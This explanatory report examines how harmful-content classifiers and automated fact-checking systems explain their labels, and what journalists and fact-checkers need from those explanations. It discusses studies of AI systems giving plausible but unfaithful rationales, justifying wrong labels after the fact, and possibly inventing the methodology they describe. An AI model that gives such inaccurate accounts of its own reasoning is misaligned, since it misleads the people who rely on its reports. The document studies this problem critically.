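# Explanations in harmful-content classification for journalists and fact-checkers: what they add and when they mislead

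## Harmful-content classifiers and the kinds of explanation they give

A harmful-content classifier assigns a text, image or claim a score or a label such as hateful, toxic or false. Social media platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and fact-checking organisations use related systems to pick out doubtful claims and look for evidence about them. Many classifiers now give a reason with the label, usually a few sentences from a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The reason is meant to help people work faster and catch more of the classifier's mistakes. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the system produced the reason and what the reader takes it to be.

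### What the classifier judges, and for whom

In the simplest case, a classifier takes a post and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns that number into a label. For example, any post that scores above 0.5 might be labelled hateful. For a meme, the input is the picture and the words on it. For a claim, the input is usually the claim and a handful of documents.

Hate speech and falsehood call for different judgements, though. Whether a post is hate speech depends on a policy, meaning the written rules of a platform or organisation. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, illustrate this with the sentence "Artists are parasites". It is insulting and dehumanising, but the policy in their example, which follows Facebook's, forbids such comparisons only when they target a group for a protected characteristic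 such as race, religion or disability. Profession is not a protected characteristic. A classifier trained only on examples of abusive and harmless posts cannot learn that rule, and they think this is why so many classifiers flag posts merely for mentioning women or gay people. Human readers also disagree about the label and, as Muscato, Chen and colleagues point out in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), about which words justify it. A policy settles some of these disagreements, because a moderator has to reach one decision per post however much opinions differ.

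Automated fact-checking systems judge claims against evidence rather than a policy, and they have to find that evidence first. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, describe the usual process: software detects a checkable claim, retrieves documents, predicts a verdict from them and generates an explanation. Retrieval is a weak point. These systems tend to use standard search engines, which rank pages by relevance, and a highly relevant page can still be no help in deciding whether a claim is true. A system may therefore wrongly label a claim "false" either because it misjudged good documents or because it never found any.

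People use these labels for quite different decisions. Fact-checkers at independent organisations such as Snopes decide which claims to check, and later which verdict to publish. A reporter or an in-house checker decides whether a statement can go into a story. Media-monitoring analysts, who track hostile or false material across thousands of items, seldom act on a single label and instead decide whether the totals are sound enough to report. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) explains that on platforms, the system removes what it flags with high confidence, and trained moderators decide the rest, including user reports and appeals. Moderators know the policy by heart and spend seconds on a post, whereas fact-checkers spend far longer on a claim and have to show the public the grounds for the verdict. Results from moderators, or from crowdworkers paid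 by the task online, therefore need some allowance for this difference before they are applied to journalists.

### One post, five kinds of explanation

The invented post "Pensioners are snails behind the wheel and cause half the crashes in this town" contains a mild insult and a checkable claim, so a harmful-content classifier and a fact-checking system can both be applied to it. A classifier might label it hateful under a policy that protects age. The policy in the parasites example does not list age, so under that policy the post would only be rude. This example assumes that the policy protecting age applies and that a fact-checking system labels the claim about crashes false.

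**Highlights** are words or passages marked as the grounds for the label, here perhaps "Pensioners" and "snails". A common method finds them by deleting a word and running the classifier again. If the score drops from 0.81 to 0.34 without "snails", that word gets an importance of 0.47. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change at each point of the input. Single words often make little sense by themselves, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes versions that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases. For the claim about crashes, such a method could link "half the crashes" in the post to "14 per cent of collisions" in a police report, though the reader would still have to work out what the link means.

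A **rationale**, also called a free-text explanation, is a reason written in ordinary sentences, such as "The post mocks older people as a group by comparing them to a slow animal." A rationale can draw on things outside the post, such as the policy or general knowledge, so it is more informative than highlights but can also be wrong in more ways. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores hate-speech rationales on four things: an explicit conclusion, quoted words that bear on the label, a protected group that the policy recognises, and consistency among these. The example above would lose marks because it quotes nothing and doesn't conclude that the post is hateful.

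A **structured explanation** marks passages and tags each with its role under the policy. In "Pensioners are snails", "Pensioners" would be tagged as both target and protected characteristic, and "are snails" as a dehumanising comparison. In the scheme of Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, each role is a slot, and a post breaks a rule when all of that rule's slots are filled, unless the writer quotes the insult to reject it. If "Taxi drivers" replaced "Pensioners", the slot for the protected characteristic would be empty, so the label would change and anyone could see why. Some systems instead copy out the policy paragraph, so every post that breaks the same rule gets the same explanation.

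**Retrieved sources** are the documents that the system found for a claim. For the claim about the crashes, they might be the town's police collision figures and a story in the local paper. The reader has to work out how the sources bear on the claim, unless the system adds a rationale that refers to them.

A **contrastive explanation** consists of two rationales, one for each possible label. For the post, one rationale would support the claim that pensioners cause half the crashes, and the other would dispute it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, produced such pairs by giving ChatGPT the same Wikipedia passages twice, asking first why a claim was true and then why it was false. ChatGPT can produce an argument for either side, but the argument may be illogical. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune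 and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The rationale against it cited Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction.

Warren and colleagues list a few more forms of explanation in automated fact-checking: a set of rules that led to the verdict, the smallest change to the input that would reverse it, and similar past claims with the labels people gave them.

### How a system produces a rationale

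A rationale looks the same on screen however the system produced it. Systems differ in whether they produce the label or the rationale first, and in where the rationale's wording comes from.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried both orders on a reading task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Write *x* for the content, *y* for the label and *z* for the rationale. In the notation that Sun uses, slightly simplified, the two orders are:

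- Label first: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)
- Rationale first: *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sign ~ means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". With the label first, *z* appears nowhere in the formula for *y*. The label already exists before the first word of the rationale does, and a different rationale could not have altered it. With the rationale first, its text becomes part of the input to the label and can sway it. (Some systems learn to generate label and rationale jointly, which can make the two agree more often.)

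In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation helped to cause the label from whether it accurately describes how the model decided. Only text generated before the label can have helped to cause it, but text generated afterwards may still describe the decision accurately. A label-first design does not ensure this accuracy, a point that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes about systems that describe images. Putting the rationale first does not settle either question, because a model can generate reasoning and then the label it would have generated anyway.

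Calabrese, Ross and Lapata went further than changing the order by having their model fill the slots and a fixed rule compute the label from them alone. The slots therefore accurately explain that last step, but they don't show how the model came to tag "are snails" as a dehumanising comparison.

In the *e-SNLI* experiments, the rationale-first systems also gave correct explanations more often. But in a manual check of the first 100 test items, the better of these systems gave a correct explanation for only about 64 per cent of the items it had labelled correctly. Explaining first can also reduce accuracy. *ExPO-HM* (2025) compares two systems for detecting hateful memes using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The system that goes straight to the label scores 80.2, and the one that explains first scores 72.4, though the paper's new training method eliminates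 this loss. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that order made a significant difference to GPT-4's labels on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of label first, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5's. Both models are now old, but developers can still have good reasons to put the label first, whatever the effect on the rationale.

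Some systems generate text both before and after the label. The meme detector in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) generates a reasoning trace that readers are not meant to see, then the label, then a separate explanation for people to read. Only the trace could have shaped the label, because the explanation is generated afterwards.

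A rationale can also come from a second model. After the classifier scores a post, a language model that had no part in the decision receives the post and the label and generates a justification. Because it has no access to the classifier's workings, it can only justify the label it is given, and it can usually justify a wrong label too.

Models can also learn to write explanations from human examples. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes training a model on explanations that people wrote until it generates similar ones. Such a model learns how people justify a label, which may not be how a classifier chose it. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses human judgements to train the classifier itself. It trains classifiers to give weight to the words that people marked as grounds for a label, in English and in Hinglish,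 a mixture of Hindi and English. It reports that the resulting highlights match human ones better and also reflect the classifier better. This method changes how the system decides as well as how it explains the decision.

Experimenters often want explanations of known quality, so they replace the model's own explanations with gold explanations, which people wrote or checked. A gold explanation may still start as a machine draft. For the hateful memes in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o drafted a reason of at most 30 words and people corrected it.

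### Plausible, faithful and correct

The vocabulary for judging explanations owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for conflating two properties. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's label. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the distinction to language models that explain themselves, and argued that training favours plausibility. These models learn from human writing and then from the ratings of people who reward answers that sound coherent, so they become good at giving plausible reasons, but nothing in the process specifically rewards faithful ones.

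Correctness, a third property, matters at least as much for journalism. An explanation is correct if what it states about the content, the policy and the world is true. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) calls this truthfulness and notes that an explanation can be faithful and plausible but still false. For example, a fact-checking system might rely on a spoof news page and openly cite it.

An explanation can also have just one of these properties. Suppose the system labels the claim about crashes false only because the post contains no link, a pattern it picked up in training, and gives the rationale "Police figures for last year put the share at 31 per cent." If no such figures exist, the rationale is plausible but neither faithful nor correct. If the hate-speech classifier reacts to a single word and gives the rationale "Any post with the word 'snails' is hateful," the rationale is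 faithful, but it is untrue and would convince nobody. The system that reacts to missing links could also give a rationale that is correct but neither plausible nor faithful, such as "Table 7, row 12: 0.138." The figure might be accurate and might even refute the claim, but few readers could understand it, and it played no part in the label.

An explanation is most likely to mislead a careful reader when it is plausible and correct but not faithful. Suppose the classifier labels the pensioner post hateful, with the rationale that it compares older people to snails. The post does make that comparison, but the word "Pensioners" alone determined the score. This does no harm until "Pensioners enjoyed the spring market" gets the same label. A reader who took the earlier rationale as a description of the system would have had no reason to expect that. Agarwal and colleagues give a medical example,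 in which the explanation for an epilepsy prediction lists blood counts and hormone levels, but the model relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The doctor asks no further questions because the explanation is medically sound.

### An argument about the content, or a report on the model

An explanation can therefore do two separate jobs. One is to give an argument that the label fits the content, based on the words used and the relevant rule or source. A reader can check this argument directly, for example by looking up whether the policy protects age or whether the figure is in the police report. For a single fact-check this may be all that matters, because a sound argument with a sound source is just as publishable if the tool produced it by accident.

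The other job of an explanation is to report on the model, and for this it must be faithful. An analyst who wants to use a classifier on ten thousand posts that nobody will read needs to know what in a post affects its label, and good arguments about the twenty posts somebody did read are a poor guide to that. A reader usually cannot check whether a report on the model is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would have to understand the model already, and so would not need the explanation. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement altogether.

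Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether people do better work with it. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and perform better, even though every explanation misdescribes what the model relied on. Researchers therefore probe models from outside, for instance by inserting a word that changes the label and checking whether the rationale includes it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test, since each simplifies what happened inside the model, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

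### Trust and reliance

What readers do with an explanation is a separate matter. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness or intention to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its output. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong. It can come from too much trust, a slip, or a wish to leave the responsibility with the machine. The opposite error, rejecting output that is right, wastes time and loses any benefit the system offered.

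Greater trust in a classifier is not a benefit in itself. If a classifier labels 80 out of 100 posts correctly and a reader accepts 70 per cent of its labels regardless of quality, the reader accepts 56 right labels and 14 wrong ones. If fluent explanations then raise acceptance to 90 per cent for right and wrong labels alike, the reader accepts 72 right labels and 18 wrong ones. The reader trusts the classifier more but is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. A useful explanation would widen the gap between how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

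Warren and colleagues measured that gap. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, with a language model's verdict, its degree of certainty and two evidence documents they could open. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw a rationale for the model's uncertainty. The rest saw a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead, so they were in effect a label-only group, which sees the system's label without an explanation. People rated both kinds of rationale as more helpful than the restatement. Yet those who saw verdict rationales used the system's answer 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 39 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 73 and 36 per cent in the label-only group. The gap was about 37 points in both groups and 39 points in the group that saw uncertainty rationales, and statistical tests showed no effect of explanation type on reliance.

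Participants who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and reported using the evidence documents less (−0.29). The study could not establish whether the trust or the behaviour came first. Some participants wrote that distrust sent them to the documents, while others wrote that they distrusted the system because its verdict conflicted with the documents. The participants were also members of the public who had five minutes per claim and did not have to defend a verdict in print. Fact-checkers who routinely open the sources may be less at risk of relying too heavily on the system, though a deadline would make their situation more like that of the participants.

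## What ten fact-checkers said they need from an explanation

Most of what fact-checkers want from an explanation follows from having to defend their verdicts in public. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers by video call in June and July 2024, for about an hour each. Three worked in Poland and the rest in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. Eight belonged to fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had spent years at such organisations.

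The researchers advertised for participants on mailing lists, on social media and at an international fact-checking conference. They received more than 200 spam replies and 31 genuine ones, and interviewed ten of the genuine respondents. Each interviewee described how they had looked for evidence on a claim they checked recently, how they chose the verdict and how they would explain it. For any step where they thought software could help, the interviewer asked them to imagine an AI assistant and say what information it should give them. The researchers added questions about confidence scores after noticing how much attention the fact-checkers paid to them.

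### From choosing a claim to publishing a verdict

Fact-checkers find claims in trending posts and in tips from the public. Six of the ten used software for this, such as CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for monitoring social media that has since closed, or a tool from the British organisation Full Fact that picks out checkable statements in live debates. Most didn't care how these tools worked. A bad suggestion does little harm, since a person decides what to check anyway. A Nigerian journalist who had watched what the Full Fact tool flagged thought it picked out sentences with figures or with words like "highest" and "lowest". If he was right, the tool would tend to miss false claims that contain neither. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations could help expose such biases.

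Finding evidence was the core of the job for these fact-checkers, and they wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, raw data, or the person who made the claim. To check a migration statistic, one Polish fact-checker goes to the migration authorities and avoids citing news stories about the figures. Automated systems mostly rely on news articles and Wikipedia and tend to assess each document separately, whereas fact-checkers compare sources. The interviewees did use tools to work out where a picture was taken or whether an account was a bot. Six described bad experiences asking chatbots for evidence. A Ukrainian journalist, for instance, got wrong answers about public figures. Chatbots were more useful for answering questions about a long document the fact-checker had uploaded.

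At this stage they wanted to know why the system had marked a document as relevant and which part of it mattered, so they could open it and check. Sometimes the evidence isn't public and a fact-checker has to ring an expert. A system would then need to detect that evidence was missing and indicate what it was.

Several interviewees struggled to explain how they reach a verdict and mentioned instinct or long experience, but they don't rely on instinct alone. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published, and an American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check of one story about seven times as the drafts changed. The interviewees doubted that software could judge claims that are partly true or need cultural background. The verdict tools they used were mostly detectors of AI-generated media, such as Hive Moderation, which give a verdict and often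 a percentage.

The fact-checkers asked for the most explanation when a system gave a verdict. They wanted to see the evidence behind the verdict and how the system had done the check. Seven also wanted to know about the system's origins, especially its training data, partly for practical reasons. Interviewees in Africa had found that tools worked poorly with African accents, and knowing what data a tool was trained on would help them decide when to rely on it.

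In the last stage, fact-checkers write their own explanation. Some used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to improve their English or summarise an article, and one had ChatGPT write scripts for video versions. The explanation a reader needs depends on the verdict. For a false claim, fact-checkers show why it is false and where the error came from, then explain what is true. A half-true claim usually takes longer to explain because they have to add the missing context. If the evidence is inconclusive, some drop the claim, while others publish what they found and call the claim unverifiable. Automated systems tend to produce the same type of explanation for every verdict.

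### What an explanation should contain

Nine of the ten talked about replicability, meaning that somebody else can repeat the check. One Polish fact-checker's organisation spells out each step, down to the website and the page number, and three interviewees preferred free or open-source tools because readers could use them too. They also wanted software to spell out its steps. The American journalist said she would like a tool to report, for example, that it had searched every tweet an account posted in the past 12 months and then narrowed them down by keyword. One tool she had used came with a 20-page academic paper about deep learning instead. She approved of the openness but thought no journalist would understand the paper.

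The second requirement was specific evidence from the detector showing where to look in a suspicious video. One fact-checker in Poland asked for timestamps and screenshots of the moments when the lips move wrongly, or a picture of the sound wave where somebody had edited the audio. She could check these quickly and show them to her readers.

They also wanted the system to state how uncertain it was and what information it lacked, which a percentage seldom did. Four interviewees did not understand how tools calculated their scores or how to interpret the scores, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70 per cent would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that the only report with the necessary data came from a scientist with many retracted papers.

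Others found scores reassuring. An Indian fact-checker described being about 50 per cent sure that something was AI-generated and feeling more confident once the tool also classified it that way. That confidence is reasonable if the tool is usually right about such material, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is. Five interviewees ran the same item through several tools or looked for better copies of it. Comparing tools can reveal one tool's mistake, though tools trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

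Even an accurate score is of limited use to a fact-checker working on a single claim. If a system is right about 70 of every 100 claims that it scores at 70 per cent, the score helps in deciding how many of those claims to recheck, but it gives the fact-checker nothing to look up for any one of them. The reason that the Polish fact-checker asked for would give him something to look up, but reasons of this kind did not clearly improve reliance in the experiment with 208 crowdworkers.

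### Where a fluent paragraph falls short

Suppose a system labels as false the claim that pensioners cause half the crashes in a town, and gives this rationale: "Official statistics show that older drivers are involved in only a small share of collisions, so the claim greatly exaggerates their role." A fact-checker could do very little with this, even though it is clear and sounds reasonable, because it names no document and gives no figure. It also leaves open whether the statistics cover this town, and it refers to drivers involved in crashes, while the claim is about who causes them.

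An explanation closer to what the interviewees described might read: "The system searched the county police website for collisions by driver age. In last year's table, drivers over 65 were involved in 14 per cent of collisions. The table covers the whole county and does not record who was at fault." With this explanation, a fact-checker could open the table and would know to ask the police for figures for the town and about who was at fault. The explanation might also change the verdict, since the figures don't quite refute the claim.

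A language model can write the second version as fluently as the first, and it can make up the search it describes. The American journalist worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology". A developer can reduce this risk by having the software log its searches and the pages it opens, so that the account of the search does not depend on the model's description. The log would still not show how the model weighed what it found.

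The interviewees disagreed about how much this matters. Three would accept an explanation that was easy to follow and pass on to readers even if the tool did not work that way. Fact-checkers' own articles also leave things out, presenting research that can be chaotic as an orderly series of steps. A visible flaw in the lip movements is good evidence about one video even if the detector reacted to something else, but it may be a poor guide to how the detector will judge other videos.

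### How far the ten interviews carry

Ten interviews are too few to show how common a view is among fact-checkers. Warren and colleagues report that no new themes appeared after the eighth interview, which suggests the interviews covered the main concerns of people like these. But the interviewees spoke English and had volunteered for a study of AI tools, and other fact-checkers may have different concerns. The researchers expect the findings to apply also to checkers inside newsrooms, since their tasks overlap. The findings apply less directly to hate speech, where a reviewer needs to see the relevant rule as much as any source.

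An earlier set of interviews produced somewhat different results. *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers* (Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022), written for NORDIS, a consortium of Nordic researchers and fact-checkers, draws on 19 interviews, five of them with people from outside the Nordic countries. The interviewees asked for tools to monitor social networks, follow political debates, find claims, and check material in context. None of these is a tool for explaining verdicts. The report lists explainability as a condition for using a tool, but supports this mainly with earlier research. The interviewees themselves spoke more of trust, and one said, "If I don't trust the tool, I will not use it."

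Dierickx and Lindén (2023), in *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, analysed interviews with 14 fact-checkers and three newsroom managers in Northern and Western Europe. These seem to be largely the same interviews as those with the ten fact-checkers, since the average length and several quotations match, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The fact-checkers rated usefulness and trustworthiness highest among the qualities of a digital tool, and enjoyment lowest. They also wanted more transparency, but the lack of it did not stop them from using a tool that worked. Their example was Facebook's system for sending posts to its partner fact-checkers. A Danish newsroom manager used it despite doubting that even Facebook knew how it worked. Facebook also paid its partners for this work, which gave them another reason to tolerate the system's lack of transparency.

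What people ask for in an interview is an uncertain guide to what they will use, and a weaker one to what will make them more accurate. Warren and colleagues asked fact-checkers about imagined assistants, and did not have anyone check a claim with and without the explanations the fact-checkers wanted. Journalists' ratings of a working system are a little closer to a test of whether explanations help, and experiments that compare explanations with source passages are closer still.

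### Fact-checkers and generative AI since 2024

Chatbots have improved much since the summer of 2024, so the complaints about ChatGPT's wrong answers may apply less now. Fact-checkers also use AI much more. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in February 2026 for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 53 per cent had made AI tools part of their work, and another 28 per cent had tried them without adopting them. Five per cent did not use AI at all, down from 20 per cent a year earlier.

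The most common use of AI was research, at 77 per cent, followed by translation at 56 per cent and writing or editing at 31 per cent. In the NORDIS interviews, nobody had suggested automating the writing, although some found it the dullest part of the job. The survey did not list choosing a verdict among the uses, so it does not show how many organisations let AI help with that. But 73 per cent expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 13 to 6 per cent.

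A fact-check is harder to replicate when AI does part of the work. A reader who doesn't know that a chatbot found or summarised the evidence cannot retrace that step. In the same survey, 40 per cent of the organisations that answered said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 5 per cent said they do not, and about half said the question did not apply to them.

More recent interviews suggest that the requirements from 2024 still apply. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, had already found concern about a lack of transparency in a study of 38 participants at 29 organisations. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, spoke to 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025. Some used existing chatbots, while others worked at organisations that had built their own systems,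 including chatbots that check claims for the public. The fact-checkers still reported invented information, difficulty in tracing sources and uneven performance across languages. They also had trouble with the randomness in how language models generate text. The same question can produce a different answer later, so publishing the question is not enough to let a reader repeat the check.

The interviews also covered Community Notes, the short corrections that users add to misleading posts on X and that language models can now draft. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts report in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) that many of the fact-checkers welcomed help with drafting and summarising but wanted a person to review the result. One fact-checker warned that AI can sound "persuasive and confident even when inaccurate".

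## A fact-checking pipeline rated by 103 journalists

Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system that supplies much of what the interviewed fact-checkers asked for. It shows the questions it researched, the pages it found and the answers it drew from them, then generates an article explaining the verdict. The researchers asked 103 journalists to rate these outputs, and most ratings were favourable. But the journalists did not use the system to check claims, so the study measured their opinions of the explanations, not how well they worked with them.

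### From a claim to a verdict

The paper's example is the claim "Wisconsin was the last state to start paying COVID-related federal unemployment benefits." Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of Wisconsin's state assembly, made it on Facebook in June 2020. The system works through a claim like this as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes ten yes/no questions, with a reason for asking each one. Five start from the assumption that the claim is true, such as whether Wisconsin was the last state to bring in the benefits. The other five assume that it is false, such as whether records show another state starting after Wisconsin.
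2. The system puts each question to the Bing search engine and saves the text of the top ten pages. It skips fact-checkers' own websites, sites it lists as unreliable and anything published after the claim.
3. It summarises each page, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, merges the ten summaries for a question into one explanation.
4. GPT-4o mini reads that explanation and answers the question with "yes", "no" or "unverified".
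5. The system counts the three kinds of answer in each group of five questions. It passes these six counts to a classifier, which picks one of six labels: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true.
6. GPT-4o mini writes an article from the questions, the explanations and the verdict, and the system then shortens the article to a summary.

A "yes" in the first group of questions supports the claim, and a "yes" in the second counts against it. The paper gives no answers for the Wisconsin claim, so the counts here are invented. Suppose the first group gets four "yes" and one "unverified", and the second gets one "yes", three "no" and one "unverified". The classifier receives only the numbers (4, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1), without the claim or the evidence.

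Those numbers can leave out a lot. PolitiFact's *Vos mostly right with claim that Wisconsin was last state to pay*, the human fact-check of this claim, explains that there were two federal programmes. Wisconsin was the last state to pay the first, an extra benefit for unemployed people, generally $600. It started on 29 April 2020, three days after Connecticut. But Nevada started later than Wisconsin on the second programme, which was for people who don't normally qualify for unemployment benefits. So the answer to whether another state started after Wisconsin is "no" for one programme and "yes" for the other, but the system has to pick a single word. PolitiFact could explain the difference in a sentence, and rated the claim Mostly True.

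Counting also treats every question in a group as equally important. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) had tried a simpler version in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, in which the share of "yes" answers alone decided the label. On 50 claims, with questions and answers written by people, it was off by about one label on average. One claim blamed Barack Obama's election for a stock market crash. Two of its four questions had the answer "yes", so the method labelled it half true, while PolitiFact had rated it barely true. The classifier of Altoe and colleagues can learn to give a "yes" in one group more weight than a "yes" in the other, but it cannot learn to give the question about Nevada more weight than others in its group, because the counts don't show which question got which answer.

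### Which parts of the explanation produced the verdict

Write *q* for the questions, *e* for the merged explanations, *c* for the six counts, *y* for the verdict and *z* for the article. The last two steps are then:

- Verdict: *y* = f(*c*)
- Article: *z* ~ p(*z* | *q*, *e*, *y*)

The system uses the questions, the evidence and the one-word answers to reach its verdict. Changing one answer from "no" to "yes" changes the counts and may change the label. The system writes the article and its summary after choosing the label, so neither can have affected it. The model that writes the article doesn't receive the one-word answers or the counts, so it could base its argument on a question that the system had answered "unverified".

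The article draws on the same explanations as the answers, so it will probably mention evidence that mattered, but it can just as easily support a wrong label. If the classifier had labelled the Wisconsin claim false, the article could have reported, correctly and with a good source, that Nevada began paying one of the benefits weeks after Wisconsin did. A journalist who didn't know about the two programmes would have had little reason to object.

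In a later experiment, Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, had a small language model write fact-checking articles with and without the human fact-checkers' verdict. With the verdict, the score for accurate citations rose from 0.05 to 0.21, but the score for agreement with the professionals' article rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. Knowing the verdict made the articles look much better sourced without bringing their reasoning noticeably closer to the fact-checkers'. The article writer in the journalists' study doesn't get a human verdict and has to work from whatever the classifier produced.

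For a faithful account of the verdict, a journalist should therefore look at the ten answers rather than the article. Even these leave two gaps. One is the classifier. In the fixed rule that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata used for hate speech, anyone can see why a filled slot leads to a label. Here f is a pair of trained classifiers with rules for choosing between them, and a journalist cannot see why a given set of counts means "mostly true" and not "half true". The developers could fix much of this. Five answers can split into "yes", "no" and "unverified" in only 21 ways, so two groups allow 441 combinations, and a table could list the label for each. (One version also sends claims about policy to a separate classifier and would need a second table.)

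The other gap is that the language model may have answered from memory, in which case the explanation on the screen would not be what produced the answer. GPT-4o mini's training data runs to October 2023, so it may well include PolitiFact's 2020 article on Wisconsin. Altoe and colleagues instructed the model in the prompts to use only the supplied text, and they also tested the system on 37 claims published after October 2023. It did about as well on these as on the older ones. However, all 37 were false, and the researchers treat the result as a good sign rather than proof.

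*In the Media* (2025), a notice from INESC-ID, the Lisbon research institute behind the system, advertises "full transparency". That claim is fair for the search and the sources, which a journalist can open and check, but not for how the system turns counts into a label.

### How often the verdict is right

The system reached a soft accuracy of 80 per cent on political claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Soft accuracy counts a label as correct if it is at most one step away from the human one. For the Wisconsin claim, "half true", "mostly true" and "true" would all count as correct, which is three of the six labels. A system that always answered "half true" would have a soft accuracy of about 61 per cent on the claims used to train the classifier.

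Scoring this way is defensible because fact-checking organisations often disagree about the exact label, and a system that matched one of them perfectly might only have learned that organisation's habits. Still, telling readers that a claim is true is quite different from telling them it is half true.

Altoe and colleagues' system scored 5.5 points higher than the system with web evidence in Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, which scored 74.5 per cent. The newer system also used better language models. Altoe and colleagues report a 12-point improvement because they take the previous best to be 68 per cent, the score of another version in the same 2023 paper. That version saw only the claim and details such as who made it, with no evidence, and its score was meant as a lower bound. The older system with web evidence got the exact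 label right only 33 per cent of the time, and Altoe and colleagues don't report this figure for theirs.

The system did worse on a mixed set of 414 claims from PolitiFact, the *Washington Post* and Snopes, with "pants on fire" and "false" merged into one label. Its soft accuracy was between 66 and 70 per cent, reaching 70 only after the researchers removed unverifiable claims and claims about photos and videos. So roughly three in ten verdicts were at least two labels off. Current language models would probably answer the ten questions better than these 2024 models.

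### What the journalists rated

The researchers recruited the journalists through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 103, 93 per cent had dedicated fact-checking experience, and about three quarters had more than two years of it. They match the system's intended users much more closely than the crowdworkers in most experiments do, although Prolific's "journalist" category relies on people reporting their own jobs.

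The journalists first read a description of the process, with a diagram and a worked example, and rated it. They then rated the questions, explanations and summaries the system had produced for five claims. To avoid prompting opinions about AI, the researchers introduced the study as research on making fact-checking "more explainable, transparent, and trustworthy". That wording may have encouraged the journalists to look for those qualities.

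| Per cent of journalists | Adequate | High | Exceptional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 36.3 | 49.6 | 6.2 | 92.1 |
| Trustworthiness | 31.0 | 55.8 | 6.2 | 93.0 |
| Transparency of the process | 36.3 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 90.3 |
| Transparency of source selection | 45.1 | 33.6 | 4.4 | 83.1 |

The totals are the figures that the paper emphasises, and they include everyone who chose "adequate", the middle of five options. Without those people, 62 per cent rated trustworthiness as high or better, and only 38 per cent said this of source selection. (The percentages fit 113 answers and not 103, which the paper doesn't explain, but ten extra answers would not change the picture.)

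The written comments support this finding: some journalists worried about where the evidence came from and whether it was politically biased, and they wanted clear criteria for both. The researchers suggest adding reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. The ratings would help with unreliable sites, but they wouldn't give the fact-checkers in the earlier interviews the primary sources they wanted.

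The journalists compared the generated summaries with ones written by human fact-checkers. In 81.2 per cent of evaluations, they found the generated summary at least as credible and rigorous as the human one, and in 60 per cent they found it more so. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which was which. They gave less favourable ratings for whether the two summaries agreed on the facts, with an average of 2.79 out of 4, and judged them factually aligned in 67 per cent of evaluations.

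Journalists found the generated summary at least as credible as the human one in 81 per cent of evaluations, but found the two aligned in only 67 per cent. So in at least 14 per cent of evaluations, a journalist saw that the summaries differed on the facts and still found the generated one no less credible. The journalist may sometimes have been right, since human fact-checkers make mistakes too, but we can't tell when from the credibility ratings.

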